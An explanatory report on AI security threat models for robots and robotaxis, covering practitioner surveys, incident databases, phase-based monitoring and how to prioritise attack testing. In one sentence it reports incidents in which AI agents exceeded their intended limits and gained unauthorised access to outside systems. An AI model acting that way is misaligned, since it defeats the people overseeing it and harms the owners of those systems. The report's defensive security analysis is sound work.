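In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could see or change in their AI systems, and compared the answers with the assumptions about access in research papers.

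| What an attack needs | What research often assumes | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion: the model itself and the ability to submit inputs | The attacker has both | Outsiders had both in 4.1% of cases |
| Black-box evasion: the ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 100 to 1,000 attempts, in most of the papers compared | Outsiders had this access in 34.6% of cases, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed 100 to 1,000 attempts |
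| Poisoning: control of some training data | The attacker changes 10% to 30% of the data | 6.6% made their training data publicly accessible |

Practitioners tended to allow either very few attempts or an unlimited number, so the range that researchers studied most was among the rarest in practice. The researchers conclude that academic threat models are often too generous to the attacker, though each of the six attack types they examined was possible in some real systems. Training data was more exposed than the last row suggests, because companies that keep their final dataset private may still have collected part of it from public sources.

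These percentages can't be applied directly to robots, because only 9.2% of the respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The survey also covered only access that practitioners knew about, so the real threat may be greater. Attackers' access also differs in a physical setting. Almost anyone can submit an input to a robotaxi by putting an object in front of its camera, but a person on the pavement sees only how the car moves, not what its model detected, and needs another car to drive past for each attempt.

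*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collects 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new cases. Many resulted from neglect of established security and privacy practices. Bieringer and colleagues list this collection as the only one of nine that draws on anonymous reports, which may bring in cases that companies would not publish under their own names. The sample is still not representative, because it is small and comes from organisations willing to talk.

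### What has changed since 2024?

More recent papers largely repeat these conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects intruders in computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It adds that outsiders normally can't see or query the model. Neither reason fully applies to a robot that operates in public.

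*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) still found relatively few documented attacks on AI in operation. It says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model. But it cites the studies from 2022 to 2024 for that claim, so it doesn't independently confirm that attackers still behave this way.

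The traffic cones and the hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuums fit the pattern, but two cases are too few to show a trend. Simple attacks, such as putting a cone on a bonnet, may also be easier to recognise than an optimised pattern on a sign, which might look like dirt.

The expectation that attackers will prefer simple methods also depends on costs, which can change. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Those incidents did not involve robots, and they don't show that criminals now use optimised attacks, but they make it less safe to assume that work which once required a skilled specialist will remain expensive.

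### Monitoring incidents as public health monitors disease

Health authorities also have to act on incomplete counts. During an epidemic, the number of recorded cases depends on testing and reporting delays as well as how many people are ill. Abraham and colleagues propose treating AI incidents similarly, by estimating which of six phases a type of harm has reached. The examples below are invented.

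| Phase | Meaning | How it might look for attacks on delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident | No operator has reported a deceived sensor |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic | Operators report one or two a year |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Reports double while the fleet grows by a tenth |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high | Robots in most cities are attacked every week |
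| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue but are fewer and less severe | Attacks continue, but most robots stop safely |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and mild | A few attempts a year cause brief delays |

To choose a phase, analysts first correct incident counts for late reports, since vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. They then divide the counts by exposure and adjust for surges in media attention. The researchers tried to automate the final decision but concluded that statistics were not enough and a panel of experts should make it.

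Vehicle incidents are an unusual case in which the AIID can be checked, because California makes collision reports compulsory. The AIID had between 0 and 4 vehicle incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

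When the researchers assigned phases using each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID, because its 75 incidents included supervised Teslas and some events outside California. The paper also gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but describes it as 85. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but only a large correction would turn such a weak match into a strong one. If news reports track collisions this poorly, they are unlikely to do better with attacks that may leave no visible trace.

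The researchers also used California's mileage data to estimate incidents per million miles. This rate fell from December 2020 to November 2024, while AIID incident counts were almost flat. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. McGregor told a workshop in May 2026 that autonomous cars were being deployed more widely and getting safer per mile.

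The phases need careful interpretation. The researchers put any month without an incident in "no evidenced occurrence", even if someone died the month before. That phase covers 73 of the 128 months they studied. The researchers have tried the expert method only informally, using AIID reports to identify turning points such as Cruise's expansion and its withdrawal after the 2023 dragging. They already knew this history, so the trial can't show that a panel would recognise a turning point as it happened.

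Mengesha and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to compare exposure and harm per unit of exposure between two periods. They call the harm "escalating" if both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per unit falls. Comparing periods helps with under-reporting, because if one attack in ten is reported in both years, a doubling of reports still means a doubling of attacks. The comparison stops working if the proportion reported changes, for example because journalists lose interest.

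They also advise analysts to abstain when experts' plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Attacks on robot sensors could easily meet that condition. If a city has one recorded attack, and experts think the share of attacks that get recorded could be anywhere from one in a thousand to all of them, the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 1,000.

### Should records decide which attacks to test first?

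One position is that incident counts should guide which attacks are tested first, because testing time is limited and the records identify methods that people have actually used. If strangers take over robots through weak passwords, a company that spends its budget on elaborate patterns for deceiving cameras leaves the easier attack unaddressed. Abraham and colleagues suggest a similar order for governments, which might only passively monitor harms in the first two phases but would immediately assign investigators to those that are expanding rapidly or are endemic and unmitigated.

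The opposing view is that rare but catastrophic attacks need testing even if none has been recorded. If the phases were applied strictly, an attack that could disable every robotaxi in a city would get only passive monitoring until it happened. Abraham and colleagues themselves warn that the first phase means "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

A calculation with invented figures shows what separates the two sides. Suppose that protesters block 100 of a company's robotaxis each year, at a cost of $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. Nobody has ever taken over the whole fleet, but doing so once would cost $500 million. The takeover has the higher expected cost if its yearly probability is above

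$100,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.02%

That is once in 5,000 years. If the company has operated for five years without a takeover, the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6 a year, 3,000 times the break-even rate. The record is far too short to show that the takeover matters less than the protests.

Tests can also find failures that would take a long time to appear in incident records. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, who trained a learning system against disturbances chosen to make it fail rather than against random ones. This exposed failures that the system would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to encounter. An attacker might not be able to find and cause the same failures, since the researchers had much more control over the system than an outsider would.

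The objection to testing for attacks that have no recorded incidents is that almost any imagined disaster can justify a test if it would do enough harm. A company could spend its whole budget on such scenarios and miss a default password that lets an attacker take control of its machines. Testers therefore need some evidence that an attack is feasible before they include it, such as a demonstration on a complete machine or a disclosed vulnerability that an outsider could reach.

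A company can use incident records to decide which common attacks to test first, and reserve part of its testing budget for feasible attacks with very severe consequences. Pustozerova and colleagues take a similar view of AI agents. They accept that sophisticated attacks are currently rare but want companies to prepare for them, because the impact could be high and an agent's autonomy could increase it.

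### What can a threat model take from records?

Suppose an operator of delivery robots is writing a threat model, which states who might attack the robots, what access and aims they would have, and which classes of attack they might use. Incident records can fill in some parts of this model better than others.

| Part of the threat model | What records can supply | What needs another source |
|---|---|---|
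| Attackers and aims | Protesters, vandals and remote hackers have interfered with machines | Who might gain from attacking this fleet in future |
| Access | Routes that have worked, such as touching a vehicle or logging in remotely | Weaknesses in the operator's own robots, from a security audit |
| Attack classes | Methods that someone has used at least once | Untried methods, from demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities |
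| Consequences | Injuries and damage after similar malfunctions, including accidents | The effect of many robots failing together, from simulation |
| Likelihood | A minimum number of past attacks | Exposure, the proportion of attacks reported, and expert judgement about what may change |

The operator should not copy the AIID's share of intentional incidents into the last row, since that share mostly reflects deepfakes and fraud. It also should not rate sensor attacks "unlikely" because it has no record of one. If its robots have covered a million miles, it could write that it recorded no attacks over that distance, but that up to about 30 would be consistent with that record if it notices one in ten. It could add that the estimate assumes attackers keep behaving as they have so far. It should then list the events that would make it revise the estimate, such as a newly disclosed flaw in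 the robot's sensors or the first attack on a competitor using the same model.
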